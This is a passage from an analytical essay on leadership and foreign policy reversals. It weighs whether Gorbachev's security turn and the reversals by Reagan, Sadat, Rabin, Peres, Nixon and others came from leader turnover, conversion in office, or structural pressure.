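On February 28, 1987, Gorbachev dropped the package and offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The main weapons at issue were the Soviet SS-20s and the American Pershings, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. In April he agreed to give up the Oka, a newer missile whose tested range of 450 kilometers put it outside the negotiations. Zubok writes that Soviet military leaders were shocked.

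On May 28, 1987, Mathias Rust, a German teenager and amateur pilot, flew a small plane from Finland to Moscow and landed beside the Kremlin. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to remove the defense minister and choose a successor with no expertise in arms control. By the end of 1988, he had replaced the entire top echelon of the defense ministry and General Staff and every military district commander. Akhromeyev tried to resign after Reykjavik, but Gorbachev appealed to his patriotism and made him a personal adviser. Akhromeyev then helped persuade other officers.

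Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return and would withdraw armored divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991. According to Cherniaev, the speech contained no trace of Marxist-Leninist philosophy, whereas the party congress report of February 1986 had included class conflict.

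That contrast is good evidence that Gorbachev's public position changed while he was in office. It is weaker evidence about his private beliefs, since he needed the support of the congress in 1986 and of a Western audience in 1988. However, the troop cuts were hard to reverse, so the speech can't have been only a change in tone.

### Four years to leave Afghanistan

The Soviet army had been fighting in Afghanistan for about five years when Gorbachev took over. Cherniaev says Gorbachev made the war his top priority immediately, but its conduct did not change much at first. In May 1986, by Cherniaev's account, Gorbachev told the Politburo that military victory was impossible and called the result "a total defeat." The Politburo then decided to bring home just five regiments.

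Nobody on the Politburo questioned the need to leave Afghanistan, but its members discussed the war more than two dozen times from 1985 to 1988, mainly because they wanted to leave behind a stable government and avoid a humiliating exit like the American one from Vietnam. Military analysts warned that more people could die in a withdrawal than had died in the invasion. In early 1987, Gorbachev wanted to bring the United States and Pakistan into a settlement. In March 1988, he set the withdrawal to begin in May, by which time 13,000 Soviet soldiers had died and 43,000 had been wounded. The last troops left on February 15, 1989.

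Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union from November 1982 to February 1984, had apparently reached the same conclusion before Gorbachev. Georgi Arbatov, director of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada, told Stein that a policy review had convinced Andropov that there was no military solution in Afghanistan. The war continued anyway, which illustrates Levy's point that a leader can learn something without changing policy. Andropov's review also covered only Afghanistan, not Soviet security more generally.

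Gorbachev had less reason to defend the invasion of Afghanistan than Leonid Brezhnev, who ordered it. Under Croco's definition, Gorbachev was culpable because he belonged to the same party as the leader who started the war, but he didn't talk as if he were. In April 1988, he described the intervention to the Politburo as a decision "which had been made before us."

### How much economic decline explains

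Soviet weakness is the most obvious alternative to Gorbachev as the explanation. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that changes in the structure of global production put the Soviet Union under far more pressure than scholars had recognized. Western companies were spreading research and production across borders, while the Soviet economy remained largely cut off from this process. On this view, new ideas resulted from material decline and had little independent effect on policy.

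Considerable evidence suggests that strained resources pushed the Soviet leadership toward disarmament. Gorbachev told colleagues before the Reykjavik summit that the country would lose another arms race because "we are at the limit of our capabilities." Several Politburo members who later opposed his domestic reforms, including Yegor Ligachev, wholeheartedly supported the steps toward disarmament. Their agreement on this, despite their other disagreements, suggests that the need for disarmament may have become hard to dispute.

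But Gorbachev's predecessors had faced much of the same decline. Cherniaev says that both Andropov and Chernenko knew the country was in a critical state and continued on the old course. Andropov walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles after NATO began deploying its Pershings. Brooks and Wohlforth could fairly reply that both men were ill and held power for little more than a year each, and that economic pressure accumulates. Andropov's and Chernenko's record shows only that a Soviet leader could resist the pressure for some time.

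The timing of Gorbachev's early disarmament offers also suggests that saving money immediately was not their only aim. Zubok dates serious pressure on the budget to the end of 1988 and blames it partly on Gorbachev's own mistakes in economic reform. By then, Gorbachev had already offered the cuts at Reykjavik and signed the INF Treaty. Soon after Reykjavik, he told the Politburo not to touch the money for defense. The record isn't entirely consistent, however, because Cherniaev mentions a reduction in the military budget in 1986.

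SDI also put less economic pressure on the Soviet Union than it appeared to. Soviet designers had been studying ways to defeat it since 1983 and had narrowed about 200 options to 30. They estimated that these countermeasures would cost a tenth as much as the American program. Some of the designers wanted money for new weapons, so the estimate may have been too low. If it was even roughly right, Gorbachev could have countered SDI without giving up parity.

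Economic decline explains why retrenchment appealed to Soviet leaders much better than it explains the form retrenchment took. A poorer Soviet Union could have bargained for equal cuts, frozen its arsenal, or left Afghanistan without changing the rest of its policy. Gorbachev instead chose to give up more missiles than the United States did and to abandon the doctrine that had justified them.

### An uncommitted thinker with a strong motive

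In Stein's account, Gorbachev was an uncommitted thinker on security policy because he knew little about it. He was also highly motivated to learn, because his domestic reforms depended on a calmer relationship with the West. Soviet security was what psychologists call an ill-structured problem, one with no agreed goal or set of possible solutions. Stein argues that he worked out a new definition of the problem by trial and error, revising his ideas when an approach failed.

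At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev made any arms agreement conditional on limits to SDI, the US missile defense program, and the summit failed. Within five months he had separated intermediate-range missiles from the SDI dispute, and in December 1987 he signed the INF Treaty. He could act before he had finished rethinking Soviet security because each round of talks quickly showed him what Washington would accept.

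Two stories illustrate Gorbachev's ignorance of nuclear planning. At a 1987 meeting about SDI, he asked whether a missile could be turned back after launch. During a simulated American attack, he refused to order retaliation even for training purposes. A leader with decades of experience in nuclear planning would have found the question and the refusal naive, but would also have had far more to unlearn.

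Gorbachev probably stood out more for his motive to learn about nuclear weapons than for his ignorance of them. If the general secretary and the defense minister had kept nuclear details to themselves, most of the Politburo must have known as little as he did. His views on capitalism were much more fixed than his views on weapons. He took office with a conventional communist view of American intentions and needed at least two years to shed most of it.

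The belief scores in the previous section support Stein's timing, since Gorbachev's view of the world changes only from 1987. Cherniaev also insists that the new thinking was not fully formed in 1985 but developed through Gorbachev's work as leader. This part of Cherniaev's account is fairly credible, because an aide who wanted to flatter Gorbachev might have preferred to say that he had been right all along.

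### Experts who were waiting for a listener

Soviet specialists had developed many of the ideas before Gorbachev took power. In the early 1980s, researchers at IMEMO, a Moscow institute that studied the world economy and international relations, were already writing about global interdependence. Alexander Yakovlev became its director in 1983, after ten years as ambassador to Canada. His published articles remained fiercely anti-American, but inside the institute he encouraged much less orthodox work. After 1985, Gorbachev moved him into the party leadership, and the next director, Yevgeny Primakov, also became one of Gorbachev's advisers.

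This suggests an explanation in which experts supply the ideas and a well-connected person brings them to a new leader who is looking for answers and willing to try them. It fits the timing well, since IMEMO's ideas had little effect on policy under Andropov and Chernenko but a good deal more under Gorbachev, who had his own reasons for wanting to reduce military competition.

Cherniaev thinks it misrepresents the new thinking to treat the institutes as its authors, and says that academics suggested some of its elements only after Gorbachev had set the course. He is probably too dismissive. Stein traces the phrase "new thinking" to two foreign policy specialists, Anatoliy Gromyko and Vladimir Lomeiko, and Zubok found high-placed analysts writing about it in 1982 and 1983. Cherniaev may still be right that Gorbachev supplied the will to act, since people in Moscow had discussed new thinking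 for years, but it did not curb the arms race until someone with the power to give orders adopted it.

Archie Brown, a political scientist at Oxford, puts most weight on the power of the general secretary's office. In an account of his own book for Rorotoko, he argues that the change required that power together with new ideas and bold leadership. The concession on the Oka missile shows how much the office mattered. Gorbachev could bypass his own generals to make it, whereas an American president would have had to defend such a concession before the Senate.

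### If the Politburo had chosen someone else

Whether the Soviet reversal required Gorbachev depends on what another leader would have done. *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) reports that Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who studies disarmament, thinks events would have been completely different without Gorbachev's skills, beliefs and values. Brooks and Wohlforth see no real alternative to what Gorbachev did. Brown, in *The Human Factor*, rejects the idea that Western strength left Moscow with no choice.

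George Breslauer and Richard Ned Lebow used a thought experiment that put other plausible leaders in the places of Gorbachev and Reagan. Fred Greenstein (1998), in *The Impact of Personality on the End of the Cold War*, also included the two countries' foreign ministers. The method is useful because it replaces the vague question of whether "leaders matter" with questions about particular people.

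Two of Gorbachev's rivals in 1985 were Viktor Grishin, the party chief in Moscow, and Grigory Romanov, who oversaw the defense industries. Either would have inherited a Politburo that wanted to resume arms talks and was tired of the war in Afghanistan. Either man would probably have resumed the talks and looked for a way out of the war, perhaps as slowly as Gorbachev did or more slowly.

It is much harder to imagine either of them making the unequal cuts of 1987 or giving the speech of 1988. Before Gorbachev took a position, the General Staff and Gromyko wanted to concentrate on SDI and preserve parity. Boris Ponomarev, who had run the Central Committee's international department for decades, complained privately that the Americans should be the ones to change their thinking. A leader without Gorbachev's reform program would have had little reason to overrule these officials.

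The Politburo supported Gorbachev's proposals, but its other members might never have made them on their own. Gromyko and the head of the KGB praised the Reykjavik summit largely as a propaganda victory, and they were speaking to Gorbachev, who could dismiss them.

A different Soviet leader would probably have made the largest difference in Eastern Europe in 1989, when communist governments fell and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Gorbachev* claims that no other Soviet or Russian leader would have shown such restraint. That claim is too strong to prove, but earlier leaders had sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so there is at least a precedent for intervention.

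### Turnover first, then conversion

The answer depends on which part of Soviet policy one looks at.

| Part of the reversal | Gorbachev's position in 1985 | What changed later | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in Afghanistan | Wanted a way out, as Andropov apparently had | Accepted a role for the United States and Pakistan, then set a date | Mostly structural pressure, helped by turnover |
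| Nuclear weapons | Wanted talks and lower military costs | Gave up parity and separated missiles in Europe from SDI | Turnover followed by conversion |
| View of the United States | Saw Reagan as the leader of a hostile camp | Came to treat him as a partner | Conversion |
| Eastern Europe | Promised to stop interfering | Kept the promise when it became costly | Turnover |

The Soviet reversal came from a new leader who then changed his mind. Gorbachev took office with a program of domestic reform, no stake in the nuclear buildup and the power to replace officials, but without a finished security policy, which he developed over roughly the next three years. The change of leader mattered because his predecessors had done little with similar information. It doesn't fully explain the reversal, however, because nothing in his record as of March 1985 suggests that an observer who knew his beliefs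 then could have predicted the UN speech.

The Eastern European row is the least certain. Promising to respect allies' independence carried little risk in 1985, when the allies had communist governments that obeyed Moscow anyway. Gorbachev may have meant the promise from the start, or he may have discovered how far he would go only when he had to keep it. He also expected reformed socialism to survive in Eastern Europe, so he seriously misjudged at the outset what his restraint would allow.

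### What the persuaders contributed

Outsiders contributed most clearly to the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing. Evangelista, whom Zubok quotes, credits the international disarmament movement with the initial idea and, even more, with the moratorium's continuation until February 1987, although the United States refused to join. Zubok thinks Gorbachev partly used Western activists to influence public opinion. But the moratorium deprived the Soviet military of opportunities to test weapons for a year and a half while the United States remained free to test, so Gorbachev was doing more than trying to influence opinion.

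Scientists also had unusually good access to Gorbachev. After the Geneva summit, he brought the physicist Evgeny Velikhov and the space scientist Roald Sagdeyev into his inner group of advisers. Sagdeyev had run the official Soviet committee that dealt with Western campaigners for a nuclear freeze. Gorbachev later recalled that when he took control of the arsenal, he already knew the research on "nuclear winter," the cooling of the climate that could follow a nuclear war. It is hard to say how much any of these people changed his mind, because he chose advisers who wanted to take policy in the same direction he did.

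Foreign leaders mostly gave Gorbachev information about Reagan. In the summer of 1986, the French president, François Mitterrand, told Gorbachev to distinguish Reagan from the American arms industry and described him as a man with intuition who might want to change the status quo. Richard Nixon, the former American president, assured Gorbachev that Reagan took relations with Moscow personally. This was diagnostic learning in Levy's sense, about an opponent Gorbachev had few trustworthy sources on. Cherniaev thinks that both conversations changed Gorbachev's view of Reagan. If so, they changed it only partly, since Gorbachev was calling Reagan a liar a few months later. His own meetings with Reagan and with George Shultz, the secretary of state, probably changed his view more.

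American officials and Western scientists also kept raising human rights. Gorbachev gradually concluded that he could not expect much progress on disarmament without changes at home, and in December 1986 the KGB let the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile. The officials and scientists offered Gorbachev the better relations he wanted and made clear that the Soviet human rights record stood in the way. The prospect of better relations may have influenced him as much as any moral argument, though the two are hard to separate.

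Thatcher repeatedly told Gorbachev that a world without nuclear weapons was a dangerous fantasy, but she did not convince him. She did help convince Reagan that Gorbachev was serious. Her foreign policy adviser, Percy Cradock, complained that she had become "a conduit from Gorbachev to Reagan", as Brown recounts in Rorotoko.

Kornienko and Akhromeyev may have been the most effective persuaders on a single decision. They gave Gorbachev a finished plan when he was asking for one, shortly before a congress at which he needed something new to say. Soviet analysts who made similar arguments about interdependence in 1982 and 1983 had to wait until 1985 for a leader who asked for a new policy.

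## Incumbents who reversed their own policy

Gorbachev changed his mind in office, but he had no security policy of his own to give up. Leaders who reverse a policy they have run or defended for years are a harder test of the idea that incumbents change their minds. Ronald Reagan, Anwar Sadat and Yitzhak Rabin are famous examples. For each case, it helps to know what the leader believed before, how long he had been in office, what had gone wrong, who had access to him, what he said in private, and whether a tactical change would also explain the reversal.

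| Reversal | Time in office | Failure or shock beforehand | Who had access | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan seeks agreement with the Soviet Union, 1984–88 | 3 years at the start | Fear of nuclear war in late 1983 | George Shultz, Jack Matlock, later Gorbachev himself | Conversion, mostly after 1985 |
| Sadat makes peace with Israel, 1977–79 | 7 years | War of 1973, then stalled talks | Very few people | Turnover in 1970, followed by new tactics |
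| Peres accepts giving up territory, from 1977 | Moving into opposition | His party's loss of power | Aides and foreign socialist parties | Conversion, begun around the loss of office |
| Rabin negotiates with the PLO, 1993 | 1 year, after an earlier term | Palestinian uprising from 1987 | Peres | Turnover with partial conversion |
| Nixon opens relations with China, 1971–72 | 2½ years | Soviet-Chinese border fighting in 1969 | Henry Kissinger | Turnover |
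| Johnson limits the war in Vietnam, 1968 | 4 years | Tet offensive | Clark Clifford and senior outside advisers | Tactical change |
| Finland and Sweden apply to join NATO, 2022 | From 3 months to 10 years | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Party leaders and each other's governments | Structural pressure |

Reagan is the only one of these leaders who seems to have changed his mind mainly while in office. Several of the others already held the new view when they took power, and Johnson may never have held it.

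### Reagan and the Soviet Union

Reagan had opposed communism since his years as a Hollywood actor. In 1976 he ran against President Gerald Ford from the right and attacked détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. At his first press conference as president, in January 1981, he called détente a "one-way street." Eight years later he left office as a strong supporter of arms control. Scholars disagree about whether he began to change before Gorbachev took power or because of him.

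In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer dates the change in Reagan's Soviet policy to his speech of January 16, 1984. On October 31, 1983, Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, had said that American policy mainly aimed to block Soviet expansion and that nobody should expect a quick breakthrough. Eleven weeks later, Reagan spoke at length about the two countries' common interests, above all in peace. He called for regular high-level talks, new efforts at arms reduction and steps to prevent dangerous misunderstandings. Yuri Andropov still led the Soviet Union and had given no sign of planning radical change, so Reagan can't have been responding to a friendlier Soviet policy.

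Fischer's explanation, according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, is that Reagan had become more aware that a confrontation could escalate out of control into nuclear war. His diary gives this some support. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him greatly depressed. In early November, NATO rehearsed releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some Soviet officials may have feared it was cover for a real attack, though historians dispute how great the danger was. On November 18, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended it. This was diagnostic learning in Levy's sense, because Reagan had begun to see fear as well as ambition behind Soviet behavior.

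Fischer argues that Reagan led the change himself, after also examining the influence of his advisers and the 1984 election. The election is a simpler explanation, since many voters considered Reagan too warlike and he had good reason to sound peaceful. But if the speech had been only a campaign tactic, the old tone should have returned after he won in November, and Fischer found officials repeating the new message through 1985.

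Reagan may have wanted to talk to Soviet leaders all along and used the 1984 speech to make that wish public. This possibility is harder to dismiss. In April 1981, while recovering from a gunshot wound, he drafted a letter to Leonid Brezhnev by hand, and in February 1983 he met privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

Barbara Farnham puts more weight on Reagan's response to Gorbachev. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limber Side of Reagan* summarizes her 2001 article, in which she argues that by the end of his second term Reagan had come to see the U.S.-Soviet conflict largely as one of mutual misperception. She thinks some of his older beliefs made this easier. He expected the Soviet Union to change because he was convinced that history had doomed communism, and he thought strong personalities could alter the world. He also trusted personal experience more than anything else,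 so when he met a Soviet leader who seemed different, he could believe what he saw without giving up his anticommunism.

Reagan's private remarks fit Farnham's account fairly well. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Michael Goldfien (2025) reports that after their first meeting in Geneva, Reagan concluded that Gorbachev was less rigid than his predecessors and might make some practical agreements. When Gorbachev proposed large nuclear reductions, some American officials wanted to call the proposal a publicity stunt. Reagan wrote in his diary that he had refused. He preferred to say that the United States shared the overall goals and wanted to work out the details, because this response would expose the proposal if it was a stunt. If Reagan had fully changed his mind in January 1984, he probably would not have needed such a test two years later.

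Fischer and Farnham may be describing two different changes. Fear of war made Reagan more eager to talk, and several years of talking to Gorbachev changed his view of the Soviet Union, but only the second change led to a treaty. If the Politburo had chosen Viktor Grishin or Grigory Romanov in 1985, people might now remember Reagan's 1984 speech as campaign rhetoric, or have forgotten it. The historian Melvyn Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, similarly treats Reagan as Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable" partner. Leffler considers Reagan's empathy and willingness to learn more important than his suspicions, and his emotional intelligence more important than his military buildup.

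Tactics alone do not easily explain how far Reagan went. In 1988 he said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another time. He could have signed the INF Treaty without taking that back, and conservatives in his own party disliked both the treaty and the retraction.

### Sadat's peace with Israel

In October 1973, President Sadat of Egypt joined Syria in a surprise attack on Israel. Four years later, he flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Israeli parliament, and in 1979 Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty. Guy Ziv (2008), in *Hawks to Doves*, lists Sadat among the prominent hawks who became doves, and Hermann uses him as an example of a leader who corrected his own course.

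Goldfien disagrees about Sadat's initial position. Sadat became president in 1970, when Gamal Abdel Nasser died of a heart attack. At Nasser's funeral he told the American representative that all he wanted was peace. A few months later he surprised two American diplomats with a detailed proposal for an agreement with Israel that would reopen the Suez Canal. One of them said they had never heard anything like it from Nasser. An American official who had escorted Sadat around the United States in the mid-1960s also thought Sadat and Nasser saw things differently. Before the 1973 war, Sadat contacted Kissinger to ask the United States to mediate.

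If Goldfien is right, the belief behind the peace came to power with Sadat in 1970, and the case counts as turnover. It resembles the natural deaths that Jones and Olken studied, because Nasser's heart attack had little to do with whether Egypt was ready for peace. The main difficulty is that most of the early evidence is what Sadat told Americans. He wanted them to put pressure on Israel, so he had an incentive to sound reasonable. It is also odd to call him a dove when he started a major war in his third year in office. He may have fought to force a negotiation, which would make the war and the peace parts of the same policy.

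Sadat clearly changed his methods. Goldfien recounts that in 1977 Jimmy Carter's administration wanted a conference of all the parties, but it stalled over procedure. That September, Sadat sent a deputy prime minister to Morocco to meet secretly with Moshe Dayan, Israel's foreign minister, and in November he went to Jerusalem himself. He also became willing to settle Egypt's dispute with Israel while leaving Palestinian claims vague, which few Arab governments would forgive.

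Hermann thought that Sadat might have reconsidered the whole problem after 1973, perhaps because he viewed the war as a failure. There is little private evidence to confirm or refute this. Sadat acted as his own foreign minister and carried on when more than one of his foreign ministers resigned, so few people could report how his thinking changed.

Egypt was also under considerable pressure. Israel had occupied the Sinai Peninsula since 1967, and in January 1977 Egyptians rioted over rising food prices. A change of tactics would explain much of what Sadat did that year. After Islamist soldiers assassinated him in October 1981, his successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the peace treaty. This suggests that other Egyptian leaders could see the treaty's benefits once it existed, but not that any of them would have gone to Jerusalem to pursue it.

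### Rabin, Peres and the PLO

In 1993, after secret talks in Oslo, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) recognized each other and signed the first Oslo accord. Israeli governments had long refused to talk to the PLO, which they regarded as a terrorist organization. The prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, and the foreign minister, Shimon Peres, had both been hard-liners.

Ziv tracked how hawkish Israeli leaders were by their positions on giving up occupied territory, building Jewish settlements there, negotiating with the PLO and accepting a Palestinian state. In the 1950s, Peres arranged arms deals with France and started Israel's nuclear program. After Israel occupied the West Bank and Gaza in 1967, he opposed territorial concessions and promoted settlements. In the late 1970s, he came to accept territorial compromise and oppose more settlements. He supported talks with the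 PLO by the late 1980s and publicly endorsed a Palestinian state by 1997.

Peres took about 20 years to change his position on all four issues, beginning around the time his Labor Party lost power in the May 1977 election. Ziv thinks that Peres's contest with Rabin for the party leadership and his new role as leader of the opposition triggered the first change. Peres went on to support positions that most Israelis still rejected, so he was probably not just seeking votes or trying to differ from the new prime minister, Menachem Begin. Ziv also found that Peres's aides and the Socialist International, an association of social democratic parties, influenced him. They may have found it easier to reach him in opposition than when he was running the defense ministry.

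Another failure prompted Peres to accept the PLO. In 1987 he and King Hussein of Jordan reached the London Agreement, a plan for pursuing peace through Jordan. The plan failed, and by the following year Jordan could no longer negotiate in place of the Palestinians. Peres then concluded that Israel would have to deal with the PLO directly. This looks like causal learning in Levy's sense, because he had tried one route to an agreement and seen it fail.

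Rabin changed his views later and less fully. He was defense minister when Palestinians in the occupied territories rose up in December 1987, and was responsible for suppressing the revolt. Ziv reports that Rabin came to realize that Israel could not rule the Palestinians by force. He became prime minister again after Labor won the 1992 election, and authorized the Oslo talks. Ziv considers the extent of his transformation unclear because he accepted the talks reluctantly and a Jewish extremist murdered him two years after the first accord.

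Peres was the main person trying to persuade Rabin, although the two had been rivals for years. According to Ziv, Peres had learned from the failure of the London Agreement that he needed to involve the prime minister at every step, and Rabin came to trust him.

Ziv argues that Peres changed more than Rabin because he was more cognitively open and more cognitively complex. Cognitively open people are receptive to information that challenges their beliefs, and cognitively complex people see several sides to a situation. To avoid circular reasoning, Ziv assessed these traits partly from the leaders' statements on subjects other than the Palestinians. Peres scored highest on both traits, followed by Rabin. Begin and Yitzhak Shamir, who stayed hawks, scored lowest.

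Ziv's precaution probably did not remove the problem. He also relied on interviews with 54 people, many of whom had worked with these leaders. By the time he interviewed them, they knew that Peres had shared a Nobel Peace Prize and that Shamir had opposed the accords. Someone who knows that a man changed his mind will probably remember him as open-minded. A stronger test would use assessments written before 1977.

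The 1992 election matters more to the question of turnover than either man's personality. Peres had supported talks with the PLO for several years before then but could not make them Israeli policy. Shamir, prime minister until July 1992, would not have allowed them. At the level of government, Oslo was therefore a reversal by a new government with different supporters, even though individuals who changed their minds had prepared the way for it.

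### Nixon, Johnson and the Nordic governments

Richard Nixon's opening to China was mainly a case of leadership turnover, although Hermann counts it as a sitting government correcting itself. Nixon had been a fierce anticommunist for most of his career, but he changed his mind about China before he took office. In an October 1967 article in *Foreign Affairs*, written while he was a private citizen, he argued that the United States could not leave China isolated forever. He became president 15 months later. Fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border in 1969 gave China a reason to seek better relations with the United States, and Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, secretly visited Beijing in July 1971.

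Johnson's change of course in 1968 followed a clearer shock. At the end of January, communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive, after American officials had been claiming steady progress. The military asked for about 206,000 more men. Clark Clifford, who became defense secretary on March 1, and most of a group of senior outside advisers turned against further escalation. On March 31, Johnson stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam and announced that he would not run for another term.

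Hermann notes that scholars disagree about when Johnson changed course on Vietnam, "if ever." He authorized negotiations in 1967, probably without being ready to reverse his policy. When talks opened in Paris in May 1968, the United States essentially asked both sides to withdraw. American troop numbers kept rising until the spring of 1969. Johnson seems to have accepted that the country would not make the sacrifices needed to achieve more in the war, but he still wanted an independent South Vietnam. That is a tactical change, although his decision not to run for reelection makes it unlikely that he was acting only to save his own career.

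Finland and Sweden changed even faster. Both had stayed out of military alliances throughout the Cold War. In January 2022, Finland's prime minister, Sanna Marin, said her country was very unlikely to apply to join NATO during her term. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24. On March 8, Sweden's prime minister, Magdalena Andersson, still argued that a Swedish application would further destabilize the region. The two countries applied together on May 18. Sweden's defense minister, Peter Hultqvist, was still in office then, though he had promised only months earlier that he would never take part in such a step.

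These politicians may sincerely have changed their minds about Russia. But Marin, Andersson, Hultqvist and Finland's president, Sauli Niinistö, had different histories and had served for very different lengths of time, yet all adopted the same policy within 12 weeks. The threat therefore explains their reversals far better than their individual beliefs do. Support for membership among Finnish voters also rose, from under 30% in January to 76% in May. Finland's entry would also leave Sweden as the only Nordic country outside NATO. Ireland and Austria, which are farther from Russia, stayed neutral after the same invasion.

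### Why peace is easier for hawks to sell

Reagan, Nixon, Rabin and Begin all had reputations as hawks, leaders who prefer confrontation to compromise. According to a common saying, only Nixon could go to China, because voters would have suspected a dove of weakness. This reasoning holds only if voters know less than the leader about whether the other side can be trusted.

A peace proposal is more convincing from someone who rarely makes one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose voters think peace with a rival is equally likely to be wise or foolish. A dove would propose it every time it was wise and 80% of the time it was foolish. A hawk would propose it half the time it was wise and only 5% of the time it was foolish. If the dove proposes peace, voters should put the chance that it is wise at 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 56%. If the hawk does, the chance is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05),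 or about 91%.

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested whether voters react this way. In April and May 2017 they surveyed 1,200 American adults about a fictional president in 2027. Some participants read that he was a hawk and others that he was a dove, and the researchers varied his party separately. All read about a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. The president then either kept the existing policy or withdrew American troops and canceled military exercises, and participants said whether they approved of how he was doing his job.

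*Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020) reports that conciliation raised disapproval by 35.4 percentage points for the dove and 12 points for the hawk. The two researchers then told participants how China had responded. When China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, the dove much more than the hawk. When China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval and the dove still lost some. Participants were more confident that conciliation was in the national interest when a hawk proposed it, and they were more likely to see the hawk as a moderate.

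This makes reversals by hawks poor evidence that they changed their minds. The hawk in the example above keeps the same views throughout and acts once conditions satisfy him, but to an observer this looks like a change of heart. If hawks are also punished less for making peace, they will be overrepresented among democratic leaders who do it, and history books will describe more conversions than actually occurred.

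An advantage with voters doesn't produce an agreement abroad. Mattes and Weeks suggested in a 2018 article that Donald Trump's hawkish reputation might help him at home if he made peace with North Korea, though Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz doubted that he had this advantage. His second summit with Kim Jong Un, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without a deal. Mattes and Weeks later argued in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (2022) that a hawk's reputation may be a liability in the other country, where people have less reason to believe him.

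Goldfien thinks hawks' advantage in making peace depends on elections. An autocrat doesn't have to convince voters, so it matters more whether he wants peace at all, and doves want it more. The most promising pair would be a hawk leading a democracy and a dove leading a dictatorship. Reagan and Gorbachev fit this, as do Begin and Sadat, though Goldfien chose both cases knowing that they had ended in agreement. He also shows that leaders themselves reasoned this way. Mao told Nixon that he preferred to deal with people on the right, and Sadat complained in 1975, before Begin's election, that Israel lacked a leader who could guide its public.

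### Leaders who met the same failure and did not move

Even if every leader in the table really did change their mind, the table would not show how often incumbents do so. Suppose three leaders changed their minds after a serious failure. They would be 75% of the leaders who had such a failure if there were four in total, but only 5% if there were 60.

K. J. Holsti's eight cases have this problem too, since all eight countries realigned. He found that personality and perception were a powerful explanation in seven of them, but this doesn't show whether a leader changed his mind or a new leader took over. General Ne Win isolated Burma shortly after seizing power, whereas Pierre Trudeau had been Canada's prime minister for about four years when his government set out to reduce the country's dependence on the United States. Perception could have been important in both countries even if neither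 leader changed his mind.

Shamir is the best-documented leader who did not change his position. He was Israel's prime minister during most of the Palestinian uprising, the Gulf War of 1991 and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Rabin and Peres, who saw the same events, thought a weakened PLO would have to compromise to survive, and they worried that a growing Palestinian population under Israeli rule would eventually threaten the country's Jewish majority. Shamir thought giving land to the PLO, however weak it was, would be more dangerous than keeping the land. Ziv found that even growing public support for talks had no visible effect on him.

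This comparison counts against a strict structural explanation, since leaders of the same country drew opposite lessons from the same facts. It is less helpful for separating the effect of leaders' beliefs from the effect of their coalitions, because Shamir led Likud, whose supporters strongly favored keeping the territories, and he might have lost those supporters if he had agreed with Rabin.

Hafez al-Assad of Syria and Sadat both took power in the autumn of 1970, wanted back territory that Israel had captured in 1967, and attacked Israel on the same day in 1973. Neither had to win competitive elections. Assad negotiated with several Israeli governments in the 1990s but, unlike Sadat, died without signing a peace treaty, in 2000. Goldfien attributes this to Assad's hawkishness, though Assad may also never have received an offer that he valued as much as Sadat valued the whole of Sinai.

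Whether Begin counts as a leader who reversed himself depends on the issue. Goldfien treats him as a hawk who made peace, since he returned Sinai to Egypt, while Ziv treats him as one who remained a hawk, since he would not give up the West Bank. Both are right about what he did. Begin may have found it easier to give up Sinai because Sadat's terms let him keep the West Bank, the land he cared about most.

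Yael Aronoff's book on Israeli prime ministers comes closer to a fair sample because it covers everyone who led Israel from October 1983 to January 2006, including leaders who resisted change as well as those who became famous for it. They are Shamir, Peres, Rabin, Benjamin Netanyahu, Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon. In the opening chapter, *Introducing the Conceptual Framework* (2014), Aronoff asks why some hard-liners become peacemakers and notes that a generation can pass between a change in the balance of power and an agreement with an old enemy. The chapter titles present Shamir as "Once a Hawk, Always a Hawk," and Rabin, Peres and Sharon as having moved toward peace or withdrawal.

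Peres had begun to change long before he became prime minister, and Rabin had begun as defense minister, so three out of six overstates how often leaders changed as prime minister. Sharon is the clearest case of a prime minister who reversed his own policy in office. He had probably done more than any other politician to expand the settlements, and in 2005 he removed all the ones in Gaza. A stroke incapacitated him a few months later. When Ziv interviewed Israeli insiders the following year, one was convinced that Sharon had truly changed, and another was convinced that he had given up Gaza to keep the West Bank.

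Studies of conversion also focus far more often on why hawks make peace than on why doves become confrontational. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter recalled his ambassador from Moscow, stopped seeking Senate approval of an arms treaty and led a boycott of the 1980 Olympics. Measures of his beliefs shifted at the same time, so he is at least as plausible a convert as Sadat, though he receives much less attention as one.

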